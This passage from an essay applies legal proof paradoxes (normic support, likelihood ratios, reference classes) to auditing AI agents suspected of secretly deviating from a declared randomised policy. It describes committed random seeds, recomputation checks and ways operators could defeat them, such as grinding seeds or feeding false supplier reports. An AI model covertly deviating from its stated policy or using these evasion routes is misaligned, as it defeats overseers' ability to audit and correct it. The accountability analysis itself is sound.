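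The policy charge does less well on safety. If a belief is safe only when there is no close possibility in which it is false, the charge is unsafe, because a run in which a compliant agent happens to pick A 18 times is as close as any other. If safety requires only that such charges be mostly true in similar circumstances, it is nearly the same as the probability of guilt and depends on the base rate. When one agent in 1,000 follows the 90% policy and the rest comply, about 39% of the agents with exactly 18 orders to A are compliant.

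None of this helps with the act charge. Suppose the accuser says that the seventh order, which went to A, was a deviation. If the claimed policy would also have sent that order to A, the log would be the same either way, so the charge is insensitive even if the accuser has proved that the agent deviated overall.

### Recomputing each action from recorded draws

An operator can remove most of this uncertainty by fixing the agent's random draws in advance. Before the first order, the operator chooses a secret number and gives the auditor a cryptographic commitment to it, so that the auditor can't read the number and the operator can't change it. The auditor then supplies a second number. A standard algorithm uses the two numbers as a seed to generate a series of draws between 0 and 1. The agent's stated rule is to order from A when the draw is below 0.5 and from B otherwise. After the 20 orders,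 the operator reveals the secret number, and the auditor regenerates the draws and works out what each order should have been.

Suppose the seventh draw was 0.83 but the agent ordered from A. Given the same draw, a compliant agent would have ordered from B, so the log would have been different even on the strict definition of sensitivity. Because the mismatch has zero probability under the claimed policy, the accuser can bring even the act charge without specifying an alternative policy or a base rate. The accuser still has to rule out a fault in the equipment or the record.

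The same procedure can clear an agent. If 18 of the draws were below 0.5 and the agent sent exactly those orders to A, it followed its rule, even if the total looked suspicious.

The auditor has to contribute to the seed because an operator who chose it alone could try seeds until the draws favoured A. About one seed in 5,000 would produce at least 18 As, and a computer could find one almost immediately.

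Revealing the seed creates another problem if the agent will keep using it, because anyone who has the seed can predict the agent's later choices. Backes, Druschel, Haeberlen and Unruh (2009) addressed this with CSAR, a technique for making randomised computer systems accountable. A machine that uses CSAR can prove that it generated its random numbers correctly up to a given point without making its future numbers predictable. The researchers applied it to a server that used random sampling to calculate bills.

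Language models are harder to check, because the auditor has to recompute the probabilities as well as the draws. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) compares a provider's output with that of a trusted copy of the model given the same input and random seed. An honest provider's output may still differ, because small rounding errors vary with the hardware and with how the computer groups its work. Suppose the agent's computer gives A a probability of 0.4998, the auditor's gives 0.5003, and the draw is 0.5000. The agent will order from B and the auditor will expect A, although nobody has deviated. The auditor then has to judge whether the mismatches are too large or too frequent to be rounding errors, which is again a question of likelihood. But rounding can explain a mismatch only when the draw is very close to the boundary, so a draw of 0.83 would still show whether the agent had deviated.

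The auditor also needs the model and all the inputs it received, including prices and messages from suppliers. A company that keeps its model secret may refuse to provide them, which leaves outsiders with statistical comparisons such as the tool-choice audit that Wang and colleagues developed. Even if every recomputed order matches the log, this shows only that the model produced those choices from those inputs. The orders would still match if the operator had given the model false reports that supplier B delivered late.

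## Whether innocence would need an explanation

If a witness names Blue Bus and the bus was red, something must have gone wrong. She may have lied, or misjudged the colour in bad light. If Blue Bus owns 80% of the buses and the bus was red, nothing has to have gone wrong, because one bus in five belongs to someone else. Martin Smith thinks this difference explains why courts accept the witness but not the market share.

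He says that evidence gives a claim "normic support" if, given that evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. The witness's testimony gives normic support to the claim that the bus was blue, whereas the market share makes the claim probable without giving it normic support.

### Abnormal and infrequent

Smith calls a situation abnormal if it needs a special explanation, which is different from being infrequent. In a lottery with 100 tickets, ticket 72 is unlikely to win, but some ticket has to, so a win for ticket 72 needs no special explanation. Eyewitness errors may be fairly common, but each one has some explanation. In *What Else Justification Could Be*, Smith compares this to the difference between a law that holds "other things being equal" and a mere statistic. For example, a struck match that doesn't light needs an explanation, such as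 being damp, but a blue-headed match in a box of mostly red-headed ones doesn't.

The gatecrasher and prisoner cases are like the lottery case, in that innocence would need no special explanation. A spectator at the rodeo may simply be one of the 499 who paid, and a prisoner may simply be the one who stayed out of the attack.

Smith proposes that any finding against the accused require normic support from all the evidence taken together. A court could also require a high probability of guilt, and he sees a reason to do so. A witness's testimony may leave guilt fairly improbable because so many things can interfere with her memory or eyesight, even though any particular error would need explaining.

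The requirement has a practical advantage over sensitivity, because a court can judge normic support from the evidence alone. Smith imagines that looters carry 99 televisions out of a shop while one customer pays for his. The police stop Joe with a television, and nobody knows whether he paid. The evidence is sensitive if Joe is a thief who acted on impulse, since he would otherwise have left with nothing, but not if he is the customer. The court would therefore have to decide whether Joe is guilty before it could tell whether the evidence was sensitive.

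Smith admits that he has not shown why a legal system should care about normic support. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, suggests that normic support gives the defence something to test. A lawyer can ask a witness about the light, her eyesight or a grudge against the company. If the only evidence is the company's market share, no such question would reveal why it pointed to the wrong company. The company can still present its own evidence, but it can't defend itself by finding this kind of fault in the evidence against it.

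### A student at the bullfight

In *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, Blome-Tillmann argues that statistics alone can sometimes give normic support. For example, climate change threatens 98% of insects but not the bark beetle, and that exception does seem to need explaining. An exception needs no explanation when someone picks it at random, and in the usual gatecrasher case the organisers choose whom to sue at random. Blome-Tillmann therefore describes a case in which they don't choose at random.

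Of the 1,000 people at a bullfight, 300 paid. Leaflets in the arena say that campaigners against bullfighting were responsible for the gatecrashing. The organisers sue Luis, a 22-year-old political science student, and show that 86% of people his age and 83% of people with his kind of education disapprove of bullfighting. The protest explains why Luis was there if he gatecrashed, but if he paid, we need some other reason, such as a sister who was performing that day. His innocence seems to need more explanation than his guilt, yet it still seems wrong to hold him liable.

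The case suggests that statistical evidence has problems beyond a lack of normic support. It does not refute Smith's requirement, because he never said that normic support was enough for a finding. Luis's innocence also may not need more explanation. In *Legal Standards of Proof*, Silva credits a reviewer with the reply that Luis had some reason for going either way, and that a paying student's reason is just harder to find.

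Silva offers a version that avoids this reply. In it, Luis belongs to a family that has protested at almost every bullfight for 15 years. Security guards know their faces and turn them away, so they almost always gatecrash. Luis has never attended before. If he paid, we would need an explanation of how he got past the guards and the cashier. Silva thinks that this evidence gives normic support to the claim that Luis gatecrashed, but that a court should not hold his family's habits against him.

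Silva's solution is to require normic support that comes from the accused's own goal-directed dispositions. A disposition is goal-directed if having it is part of functioning properly, as pumping blood is for a heart. People who are functioning properly act on their choices. Silva's mother chooses to lock her car almost every time she parks, so if she left it unlocked today, there must be an explanation, such as that she was in a hurry or pressed the wrong button. No comparable disposition connects Luis himself with gatecrashing.

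This explains why a person's own record can count for more than a group's, but the bullfight case may not require this explanation. If courts should not use a man's family against him, as Silva assumes, that moral rule is enough to explain why Luis should win.

An explanationist alternative is to test whether guilt would explain the evidence, regardless of what is normal. If a spectator climbed the fence, that explains why a police officer says he did. Blome-Tillmann rejects this test. Guilt rarely explains all the evidence. It may not explain, for instance, why the organisers issued no tickets. If guilt has to explain only part of the evidence, the test is too easy to pass. For example, if Fern gatecrashed and led others to follow her, her gatecrashing would help explain the high proportion of gatecrashers, so the court could hold her liable on that proportion alone.

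### Matches by chance

A cold hit is a suspect whom the police found only by searching a DNA database for a match. If the suspect is innocent, someone may have planted the DNA or mixed up the samples. But two people can also share a DNA profile by chance, and Smith thinks a chance match needs no special explanation. A cold hit alone therefore fails his test, although courts have upheld convictions based on little else. Further evidence could make up for this. If the suspect lied about where he was, for example, the lie would need an explanation if he were innocent.

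Di Bello argues that if the possibility of a chance match rules out DNA evidence, it rules out nearly all the evidence that courts use to identify people. Nobody has shown that fingerprints are unique. An innocent person may happen to look like the culprit, and a witness's impression of a face is hardly more precise than a DNA profile.

One way to avoid this result is to ask who would owe the accused an explanation. A witness who says "he did it" would owe him an explanation if she were wrong, but an expert who reported only a match would not. Di Bello thinks this distinction has little to do with the strength of the evidence, and it would still block convictions based on DNA.

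He prefers to judge normic support relative to the information the court has. Before anyone has examined a cold hit, the suspect's innocence would need an explanation, such as a laboratory error. But if the defence investigates and excludes every kind of error, an innocent suspect could only have matched by chance, and the normic support disappears. The evidence would then fail because it had survived scrutiny. Di Bello avoids this paradox by counting a chance match as an explanation, since it accounts for how the evidence came to point to the wrong person. He doesn't count "the bus just happened to be red" as an explanation, because it adds nothing to the fact that the bus was red.

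In *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, Smith keeps his original account and accepts that it rules out convictions based only on a fingerprint match found through a database. He mentions Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose fingerprint seemed to match one from the 2004 Madrid bombings. Four FBI experts verified the match, and the authorities held him for two weeks before the Spanish police found another suspect.

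Smith thinks most eyewitnesses are different. If a bystander reports only a slim man with brown hair and a thin moustache, many men fit the description, so a suspect may match it by chance. But suppose a woman testifies that her brother assaulted another diner while she was having dinner with him. She recognised him without comparing a list of features, so if she is wrong, she must be lying or deluded, or someone must have impersonated him. Many witnesses fall between these two, because they recognise a stranger but can't say how. Smith treats their testimony as ordinary testimony, which gives normic support unless cross-examination shows that it rested only on features that other people might share.

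On this reply, most eyewitness testimony still has normic support, but a witness may lose that support if she can list everything she relied on. She keeps it if she doesn't know the basis of her judgment and says only "I'd know him anywhere." Niedermeier's mock jurors were also more willing to rely on an official's conclusion than on a match they could assess for themselves. Smith's account fits their reaction, but it is hard to see why a court should prefer a conclusion whose basis it cannot check.

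Smith also mentions a weaker relation, approximate normic support. Evidence gives a claim this support if, were the claim false, there would very probably be a special explanation. A cold hit would provide it, because an innocent person with a cold hit is much more likely to be the victim of an error than of a chance match. The evidence against a prisoner in the yard still would not. Smith does not adopt this version, but it makes a large difference to an accusation based on a log.

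### Eighteen orders to supplier A

None of these writers discusses AI agents, but the requirement rules out the group charge against them. If 99 of the 100 agents in a fleet deviated, the accused agent may be the one that complied, and that would need no further explanation.

The policy charge also fails, at least on the strict account. Under the purchasing agent's claimed policy, every sequence of 20 choices is equally probable. If none of these sequences needs more explanation than the others, a compliant agent may have chosen A 18 times by chance. A longer log would not change this. If the agent sent 180 of 200 orders to A, the likelihood ratio in favour of a policy of choosing A 90% of the time would be nearly 10³², but a compliant agent could still have produced that log by chance.

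Smith's remarks on coins support this reading. In *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* (2017), he argues that a run of 92 heads needs no explanation. But in a passage quoted in the blog post *Surprise and belief update* (2017), he says that someone who sees such a run should consider it very likely that the coins are weighted or double-headed. They should stop looking for an explanation only after ruling this out. This does not give normic support to the accuser's claim that the agent's choices were never fair, because normic support requires more than high likelihood. In *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, Smith acknowledges that on his theory nobody can justifiably believe that a coin is double-headed merely because it has landed heads many times.

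The definition even seems to favour the agent. Suppose engineers tested the agent thoroughly before its first order. If it later deviated, something must have changed it, such as a faulty update, whereas compliance would need no explanation. The test results and the log together would give normic support to the claim that the agent complied, however improbable the log made that claim. A court that also required a high probability would not have to accept the claim, but it could not find against the agent either.

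Ohene (2021), in the blog post *A Puzzle About Information, Probability and Surprise*, rejects Smith's view of coins. He argues that 92 heads should surprise us because they form a pattern, and that even if we had known the tosses were fair, we would no longer know it after seeing them. If the chance that the coins were double-headed was initially one in a trillion, 92 heads would raise the odds to about five quadrillion to one in favour. He adds that inspecting a coin is just another way of gathering evidence, and that the easiest way to check it for bias is to toss it many times.

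Counting sequences is one way to show what is special about such a run. As Lange (2008) points out, 20 heads are as likely as any other particular sequence of 20 tosses, but much less likely than ten heads and ten tails in any order. Similarly, 184,756 of the purchasing agent's possible logs contain ten As, while only 190 contain 18.

Smith replies that the count depends on how we describe the results. If each coin had a yellow dot on one side, sometimes on heads and sometimes on tails, a mixed sequence of heads and tails might show a yellow dot every time. The dots don't affect how the coins land, so he thinks learning about them should not change what we believe about the result.

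The purchasing agent shows why this reply is not enough. Like one model that Foster tested, it could always choose the supplier listed first and still leave an ordinary-looking log. A supplier's place in the list is like the yellow dot, except that an agent's choices can depend on it. A pattern matters when some plausible policy would have produced it.

The philosophers Goodman and Salow try to capture such judgments by making what is normal depend on probability and on the question being asked. If the question is how many of 20 orders a compliant agent will send to A, and the threshold is 90%, then 6 to 14 is normal under their method. Eighteen would be abnormal, so the log could support the policy charge.

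Smith objects that this approach leads to irrational bets. Suppose a lottery picks its winner by tossing 100 fair coins. Goodman and Salow's method lets you believe that between 42 and 58 will land heads. If your ticket wins on a particular sequence with 59 heads and your friend's wins on one with 58, you could believe that yours will lose but not that his will. You would then have a reason to pay him to swap, though both tickets are equally likely to win. This is a good objection to believing that a particular sequence will not occur. An accuser doesn't need that belief, because the logged actions have already happened and the accuser is asking which policy produced them.

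Smith does accept that a very inaccurate reading from a weighing scale needs explaining, even if many small random disturbances caused it. A scale's function is to measure weight, whereas 100 coins are not supposed to land half heads. The purchasing agent's function may include splitting orders about evenly between the two suppliers, if its operator wants that. Sending 18 orders to A would then be a failure. But an unlucky series of choices could have produced that failure even if the agent followed its policy exactly, so it would not prove the policy charge. Silva similarly argues that a lottery machine that was very unlikely to pick number 12 has not malfunctioned if it does.

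An accuser is more likely to succeed with approximate normic support. Suppose that one agent in 100 follows the 90% policy, and that in one run in 100, supplier B's website is down and the agent's rules send nearly every order to A. Chance produces at least 18 orders to A in only about one compliant run in 5,000. About 98% of compliant agents with such logs would therefore have had an outage, which is a special explanation, so the charge would have approximate normic support. But the probability of deviation would be only about 40%. Di Bello's paradox about scrutiny then returns. If B's server records ruled out an outage, the probability of deviation would rise to about 97%, but chance might be the only innocent possibility left, in which case the approximate support would disappear.

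A long enough log largely avoids this problem. A compliant agent would send at least 180 of 200 orders to A by chance less than once in 10³² runs. An undiscovered fault in the equipment would remain more likely than that, however carefully the accuser investigated.

### Forbidden and merely improbable actions

Suppose instead that the claimed policy never allows an order to supplier C, and the log contains one. If the agent complied, it did not place that order, so the logging software failed, someone forged the entry, or another program used the agent's account. Innocence therefore needs an explanation that guilt does not, and the log gives normic support to the policy charge. Unlike a log with 18 orders to A, it also supports an act charge about a particular order.

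A second agent's policy might allow an order to C in one run in a billion. If its log contains such an order, that may simply have been the one run, so on the strict account the charge fails. Yet the evidence against the two agents may be almost equally strong. Suppose that logging errors produce a false order to C in one run in a million. If both agents follow their policies, an order to C will appear in the first agent's log once in a million runs and in the second's 1.001 times in a million. The likelihood ratios differ by about a tenth of one per cent, but Smith's requirement allows a finding against only the first agent.

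That is a serious weakness in the strict account. If a dishonest operator gave every action a small probability, no choice or series of choices could prove wrongdoing. The approximate version treats the two agents alike, because logging errors would also cause about 99.9% of the false accusations against the second agent.

If the strict account is right, operators who want their agents to be accountable should write policies that forbid actions outright, such as "never order from C". A rule like this applies whatever probabilities the model calculates internally. Publishing a language model's own probabilities instead would forbid very little, because these models usually assign even absurd outputs a small probability.

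A policy can also set limits on a series of choices. The purchasing agent could promise to send between 6 and 14 of every 20 orders to A, so that sending 18 would break the policy. Independent random choices fall outside that range about 4% of the time, so the agent would sometimes have to override them. The limit also makes the agent more predictable, because once it had sent 14 of a batch to A, anyone keeping count would know that the rest had to go to B.

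Recording the random draws avoids that cost, because each draw then forbids one of the two suppliers and any mismatch needs an explanation.

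## Replies that keep probability as the standard

Sensitivity, safety and normic support each add a requirement to probability. Some writers think courts don't need an extra requirement, either because courts should measure probability differently or because the evidence never made Blue Bus's liability 80% probable.

### Proof as a likelihood ratio

In *A Likelihood Story*, Sullivan (2019) proposes that a court ask only how much more probable the evidence is under one side's account than under the other's. He imagines two cups that look identical from outside, one holding five white marbles and one red, the other five red and one white. He picks a cup, and you draw a white marble from it at random. The chance of that was 5/6 if he picked the mostly white cup and 1/6 if he picked the other, so the likelihood ratio is 5. Calculating this ratio doesn't require a prior probability that he would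 pick the mostly white cup, and Sullivan thinks there isn't one, because he chose deliberately. He says the same about a defendant's decision to commit a crime, and fears that jurors who need a prior will take it from their prejudices.

In this theory, each standard of proof is a threshold for the ratio. A civil plaintiff needs a ratio above 1, and a prosecutor needs at least 10. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, also treats the civil standard as a comparison between the two sides' stories. Both writers use the comparison to explain the bus case. Blue Bus's market share would have been the same whoever caused the accident, so the ratio is 1 and the plaintiff loses. The purchasing agent's log passes the same test, since 18 orders to supplier A give a ratio of 1,574 in favour of the 90% policy.

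But the likelihood ratio for the market share may not be 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by the legal scholar Christian Dahlman that, on plausible assumptions, bare statistics have a ratio well above 1. Suppose you know that one company owns 80% of the buses and its rival owns 20%, but not which is which. The odds that a blue bus caused the accident are even. You then learn that Blue Bus is the larger company, and the odds rise to 4 to 1, so this news had a likelihood ratio of 4. It counts as evidence because the larger company is more likely to have been involved in the accident, even though the accident didn't change who owned the buses. The ratio is 1 only if the court already knew the shares, and in that case they belong in the prior odds, which Sullivan's standard ignores.

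Ignoring prior odds can also produce many wrong findings. Suppose one agent in 1,000 follows the 90% policy and the rest comply. Any agent that sent at least 16 of its 20 orders to A would meet Sullivan's criminal threshold of 10, because 16 gives a ratio of about 19. About 96% of the deviating agents would meet the threshold, but only 0.6% of the compliant ones. In a million agents, however, that is about 960 deviating agents and 5,900 compliant ones, so about 86% of the findings would be wrong. Cheng criticises the comparison courts make in practice for neglecting base rates.

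Sullivan could answer that every compliant agent faces the same 0.6% risk, whatever other agents do. That is a real advantage over relying on a juror's guess about people of the defendant's religion, but a smaller one over using a base rate from an audit of similar agents. A court could also raise the threshold, but it would need the base rate to know by how much.

### Whose story the court compares

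Cheng also favored comparing stories because a plaintiff could otherwise prove each part of her case but not the whole. Suppose she must prove that a driver was speeding and that the crash injured her neck. If each claim has a probability of 0.6 and they are independent, the probability of both is only 0.36. Cheng would compare her story with each alternative separately. Speeding without injury and injury without speeding each have a probability of 0.24, and neither has 0.16. Her story is the most probable of the four, so she wins.

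The alternatives add up to 0.64, though, so she probably should have lost. The same method could be unfair to an AI agent. If there is a 40% chance that the agent deviated, a 35% chance of a supplier outage and a 25% chance of pure coincidence, deviation is more likely than either innocent explanation alone, but the agent is probably innocent because those two explanations add up to 60%.

A defendant can exploit the comparison too. Ross (2020), in *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions*, points out that Blue Bus's lawyer can tell a story that fits any evidence. If the bus left tyre marks, the lawyer can say it was a red bus with exactly those tyres. The evidence is then as likely on the defence's story as on the plaintiff's, so the ratio returns to 1.

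An agent's operator could also claim that the agent followed its 50% policy and that its random draws happened to produce the exact choices in the log. Under that story, the log has a probability of 1, compared with only 0.0015 under the 90% policy, so the ratio now favours the operator by about 666 to 1. The operator is using the same trick as an accuser who alleges a secret schedule. The remedy is to include the probability of those draws under the claimed policy, which was 1 in 1,048,576. This restores the ratio of 1,574 in the accuser's favour. But that figure is the prior probability of a story, which Sullivan wanted to do without. He would need some other rule against tailored stories, such as making each side state its account before it reads the log.

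The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo also think that courts compare stories, but without using numbers. In their theory of relative plausibility, a court asks which explanation is simpler, more coherent, and better at covering the evidence. In *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, Allen and Stein defend this approach against Cheng's, arguing that it fits how people naturally reason and avoids the paradoxes of mathematical probability.

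Lazic (2026) argues in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism* that the two theories are compatible because one describes a task and the other describes a way of doing it, as a sorting procedure is a way of sorting numbers. Lazic relies on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, who proved that judgments of plausibility must follow the rules of probability if they meet certain consistency conditions. Relative plausibility then equals the posterior odds of the two stories, and a preference for simple explanations becomes a numerical penalty on complicated ones, such as the theory that six unconnected people committed a murder together. The operator's tailored story would warrant a very large penalty.

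If Lazic is right, however, relative plausibility does not solve the bus case, because the posterior odds are 4 to 1 in the plaintiff's favor. Lazic suggests that a court can often start from even odds and treat base rates as part of the evidence, if they are relevant and admissible. The odds then stay even unless the court counts the market share, which makes them 4 to 1 again. The plaintiff's success therefore depends on whether the court may use the share, which was the original question.

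Allen and Pardo object that decision-makers simply make up the numbers. This objection has some force against Lazic, but less when the evidence is an agent's log, because the probability of each order if the agent complied can be calculated from the agent's claimed policy. The accuser still has to choose an alternative policy and a base rate.

### Evidence the accuser left out

Another group of probabilists denies that the probability against Blue Bus is 80%. Like Tribe, the legal scholar David Kaye argued in 1979 that a plaintiff who offers only a statistic gives the court a reason to doubt the claim. Dale Nance (2016) adds a separate requirement that the evidence be complete, meaning that the accuser should present what a conscientious investigation would have produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these arguments fit the bus case better than the rodeo or the prison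 yard, where the lack of evidence is nobody's fault.

Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, doubt that readers of such cases accept that there is nothing more to find, such as a timetable showing that no blue bus runs at that hour or footage of the prisoner who stayed out. They say that naked statistical evidence is a single line of evidence relying on a single statistical model, and that people hesitate because the model may be wrong. They also suggest that some of the discomfort about the prisoners comes from the unfairness of punishing one of a hundred people who are equally likely to be guilty. They don't find it clearly wrong to convict all hundred, but many readers will disagree, since that would certainly convict an innocent man.

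Relying on little evidence can be a serious fault in a case against an AI agent, because better evidence often exists. The agent's prompts might contain an instruction to favour supplier A. Fuller logs might record error messages from supplier B. An accuser with the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) could run the agent a thousand times in each recorded situation and count how often it chose A. That would test the agent's policy far more directly than examining 20 past orders does.

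Suppose an accuser has the weights but presents only the log, leaving out a test that the weights would allow. If accusers who are right omit such a test one time in ten, and accusers who are wrong omit it nine times in ten, the omission has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. This lowers the overall likelihood ratio from 1,574 to 175. With a base rate of one in 100, the probability of deviation falls from 94% to 64%, which is too low for a criminal court but enough for a civil one. Kaye's argument therefore needs no new standard of proof, because the omission can be counted as evidence when calculating the probability.

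Lazic suggests a cruder discount, raising the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half reduces the ratio from 1,574 to about 40 and the probability to 29%. Lazic admits that choosing the power may be difficult. The discount also changes only the likelihood ratio, so it doesn't affect the bus case if the market share enters as prior odds.

An accuser's failure to present evidence is suspicious only if the accuser could have obtained it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how often the other side controls the evidence, and lists seven things that companies usually have and their challengers lack: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and software infrastructure. Challengers must often show why they need access, which they can't do without already having it.

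Two American criminal cases about TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA, illustrate the problem. In 2015 a California appeals court refused a defendant access to the program's source code, partly because published articles and patents already described its method. In 2021 a New Jersey court granted access in a similar case. The defence's argument there depended on an earlier audit of another program's code. That audit had found that the program, FST, contained a design choice that exaggerated the likelihood of guilt and could not have been discovered from the published description.

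A court should therefore ask who is responsible for a gap in the evidence. If the operator of the purchasing agent refuses to hand over the prompts, the court has no reason to doubt the accuser because they are missing, and may have reason to doubt the operator. Cen and colleagues suggest that a company that thinks any disclosure is too risky could instead let the court draw an adverse inference, which allows it to assume the missing evidence would have hurt the company. They also point out that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, the operator might keep the weights secret but run the auditor's tests under supervision.

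Sometimes neither side is responsible for the missing evidence. The developer may have deleted the old model before anyone complained, leaving only the log. The log is then the best evidence available, so the argument from completeness no longer counts against the charge. But it also no longer counts against a group charge when no better evidence is available, so it can't fully explain what is wrong with bare statistics.

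### Which group the accused belongs to

The reference class problem is that everyone belongs to many groups, and the rate of wrongdoing may differ between them. Colyvan, Regan and Ferson (2001) raised it about Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin. To estimate how much he had smuggled on seven earlier trips, the prosecution's expert used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the airport, and calculated a 99% probability that the total was at least 2,090.2 grams. But Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and toll collectors smuggle very little heroin, so the expert needed a reason for using one group rather than the other.

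In this case there is an obvious reason, since being a drug courier is relevant to how much heroin someone carries and collecting tolls is not. The philosopher James Franklin generalises this by recommending the group defined by all the relevant features together. But few people share all of them, so there may be no data on that group. The same problem arises with testimony. A witness may both describe events in detail and seem nervous, and witnesses who give detail are usually right while those who seem nervous are often wrong. If the reference class problem ruled out the market share as evidence, it would also rule out a good deal of testimony.

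Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, thinks it is a mistake to draw any conclusion about an individual from a group. Shrinking the group until only the accused remains doesn't help, because a group of one has no general frequency to apply. He also argues that the reasoning in the rodeo case contradicts itself, since it shows that none of the 1,000 spectators paid, although 499 did. A probabilist can reply that a court can give each spectator a 0.501 probability of not having paid without contradiction, and contradicts itself only if it declares as fact that each one did not pay. Kotsoglou concludes that a rule requiring specific evidence rests on moral and political values, not on logic or science.

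In the case against the purchasing agent, the problem affects the base rate but not the likelihood ratio. The rate of deviation might be one in 100 among the agents this operator runs and one in 1,000 among purchasing agents in general. The first rate gives a 94% probability that the agent deviated, and the second gives 61%.

### Copies of one model

Unlike the spectators and prisoners, many AI agents may be copies of one model, which raises the question of whether one copy's log is evidence about another. None of these writers discusses this, but the definition of a policy suggests an answer. Copies with the same weights, instructions, tools and settings have the same probability of each action in each situation, so they share one policy. For a policy charge, they are in effect a single accused, and each copy's log is direct evidence about the policy, just as each roll of a die is evidence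 about that die.

Combining logs from many copies of an agent can make a weak case very strong. Suppose an agent sends 12 of its 20 orders to supplier A, and the accuser alleges a policy that picks A 60% of the time rather than 50%. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.5. If 50 copies each produce a log like that, the combined ratio is more than 500 million. But the accuser has to show that the copies are the same and that they made their random choices independently. If they all used the same random seed, or were all affected by the same outage at supplier B, the 50 logs may provide little more evidence than one.

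Sharing a policy also changes a charge against a group of agents, because 99 of 100 identical copies cannot have a deviating policy while the other does not. If one copy did differ, something must have distinguished it, such as an extra instruction or a memory of earlier work, and the accuser should look for that.

Copies that share a policy still act separately. If the policy gives each copy a 99% chance of placing a forbidden order, about 99 copies in 100 will place one, and the accused copy may be the exception. The case against it is like the case against a prisoner in the yard, and only its own record can show what it did.

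The draft paper *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* supposes that one of two bus companies has a dangerous policy that gives each of its buses a 5% chance of crashing. Blue Bus runs 80 buses and Red Bus runs 20. There is initially no reason to suspect one company more than the other, and exactly one bus crashes. We would expect about four crashes if Blue Bus had the policy and one if Red Bus did, so the probability that Blue Bus is responsible is only 16%. If the policy instead gives each bus a 1% chance of crashing, the probability is 68%. Neither figure matches Blue Bus's 80% share of the buses, because the fault lies in a company's policy rather than in a randomly chosen bus.

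The same arithmetic applies to two AI companies, one running 80 copies of its model and the other 20. If a fault in one of the two models caused a single incident, the company with more copies is not automatically more likely to be responsible.

### Statistics that pile up

Ross challenges everyone who rejects bare statistics by adding more of them. Blue Bus runs 75% of the buses on a route and Red Bus runs the rest. The culprit left marks from a brand of tyre that 90% of blue buses and 5% of red ones have. It also lost a hubcap of a kind found on 96% of blue buses and 2% of red ones. Ross gives the percentages, and Bayes' theorem gives the odds:

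| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the bus was blue | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the buses | (sets the prior odds) | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Tyre marks added | 18 | 54 to 1 | 98.2% |
| Hubcap added | 48 | 2,592 to 1 | 99.96% |

Ross finds it hard to accept that the injured pedestrian should still lose, and suggests adding more statistics for anyone who isn't persuaded. He also adds a discarded knife to the prisoner case. The DNA on it matches the accused, and the chance of a random match is one in ten million.

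The multiplication is valid only if the features are independent. In 1964 a Los Angeles jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins of robbery after a mathematician multiplied the frequencies of features such as a beard, a moustache and a yellow convertible to get a probability of 1 in 12 million. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because men with beards often have moustaches. Ross avoids this mistake by stipulating that the tyres and the hubcaps have no known correlation.

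Those who reject bare statistics can reply that the tyre marks and the hubcap are not bare statistics. Ross says the evidence would have been the same if a red bus had caused the accident, so a sensitivity theorist must still reject it. That is true of the market share but not of the tyre marks and the hubcap, because only about one red bus in 1,000 would have left both. A finding based on them is therefore sensitive in the sense that Enoch and colleagues use.

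Thomson has a reply too. If Red Bus owns 100 buses, five have the tyres and two have the hubcap. If the two features are unrelated, there is a 90% chance that no red bus has both. The traces then probably fit only blue buses, which somebody could check by inspecting the red ones.

Martin Smith's strict account is harder to defend here. A red bus with both features would need no special explanation, so on his account the pedestrian loses no matter how many such traces the police find. Smith can at least claim consistency, because most philosophers who deny that you can know you lost one big lottery also deny that you can know you lost several small ones.

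Ross also considers whether the feeling that the pedestrian should win is an illusion. Several traces make a vivid story, and a coincidence at each step is hard to imagine. But an eyewitness's account is vivid too. If vividness discredits the verdict for the pedestrian, it also discredits the preference for witnesses over market shares, which created the puzzle.

Even a short log is statistical evidence, since each order adds only a little to the case. If the agent's log doubles in length to 36 orders to A out of 40, the likelihood ratio is squared and reaches about 2.5 million. A compliant agent would send at least that many to A about once in 11 million runs. The choice of reference class then hardly matters, since the probability of deviation is above 99.9% whether one agent in 100 deviates or one in 1,000. Anyone who still refuses to uphold the policy charge has to accept that no log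 of permitted actions could ever prove it.

Probability theory itself gives a better reason for caution. The orders are independent only if nothing else affected them all. Steele and Colyvan make a similar point about John Puckett, whom a jury convicted of a 1972 murder mainly because of a cold hit in a DNA database. The chance of a random match was 1 in 1.1 million, which suggests a likelihood ratio of 1.1 million. But if laboratory error or contamination would produce a false match for one innocent suspect in 1,000, the ratio is only about 1,000.

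Now suppose that in one compliant run in 1,000, an undetected fault sends 90% of the orders to A, and that one agent in 1,000 really follows the 90% policy:

| Orders to A | Ratio ignoring faults | Probability of deviation | Ratio allowing for faults | Probability of deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 1,574 | 61% | 612 | 38% |
| 36 of 40 | 2.5 million | 99.96% | 1,000 | 50% |

More orders in the log rule out chance, but they never raise the probability above about 50%, because the fault is as common as the deviation and leaves the same record. The tyre marks and the hubcap are stronger evidence in this respect, since a mistake about one need not affect the other. To get past 50%, the accuser needs a different kind of evidence, such as supplier B's server records or a test of the model itself.

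## What accusations do to incentives

Koehler and Shaviro defend the use of base rates by counting right and wrong verdicts after the wrongdoing has happened. But the rule a court follows also affects what people do beforehand. Some writers think the real problem with bare statistics is that a court relying on them gives people less reason to obey the law, which is a practical objection rather than an epistemic one.

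### Nothing to gain by paying

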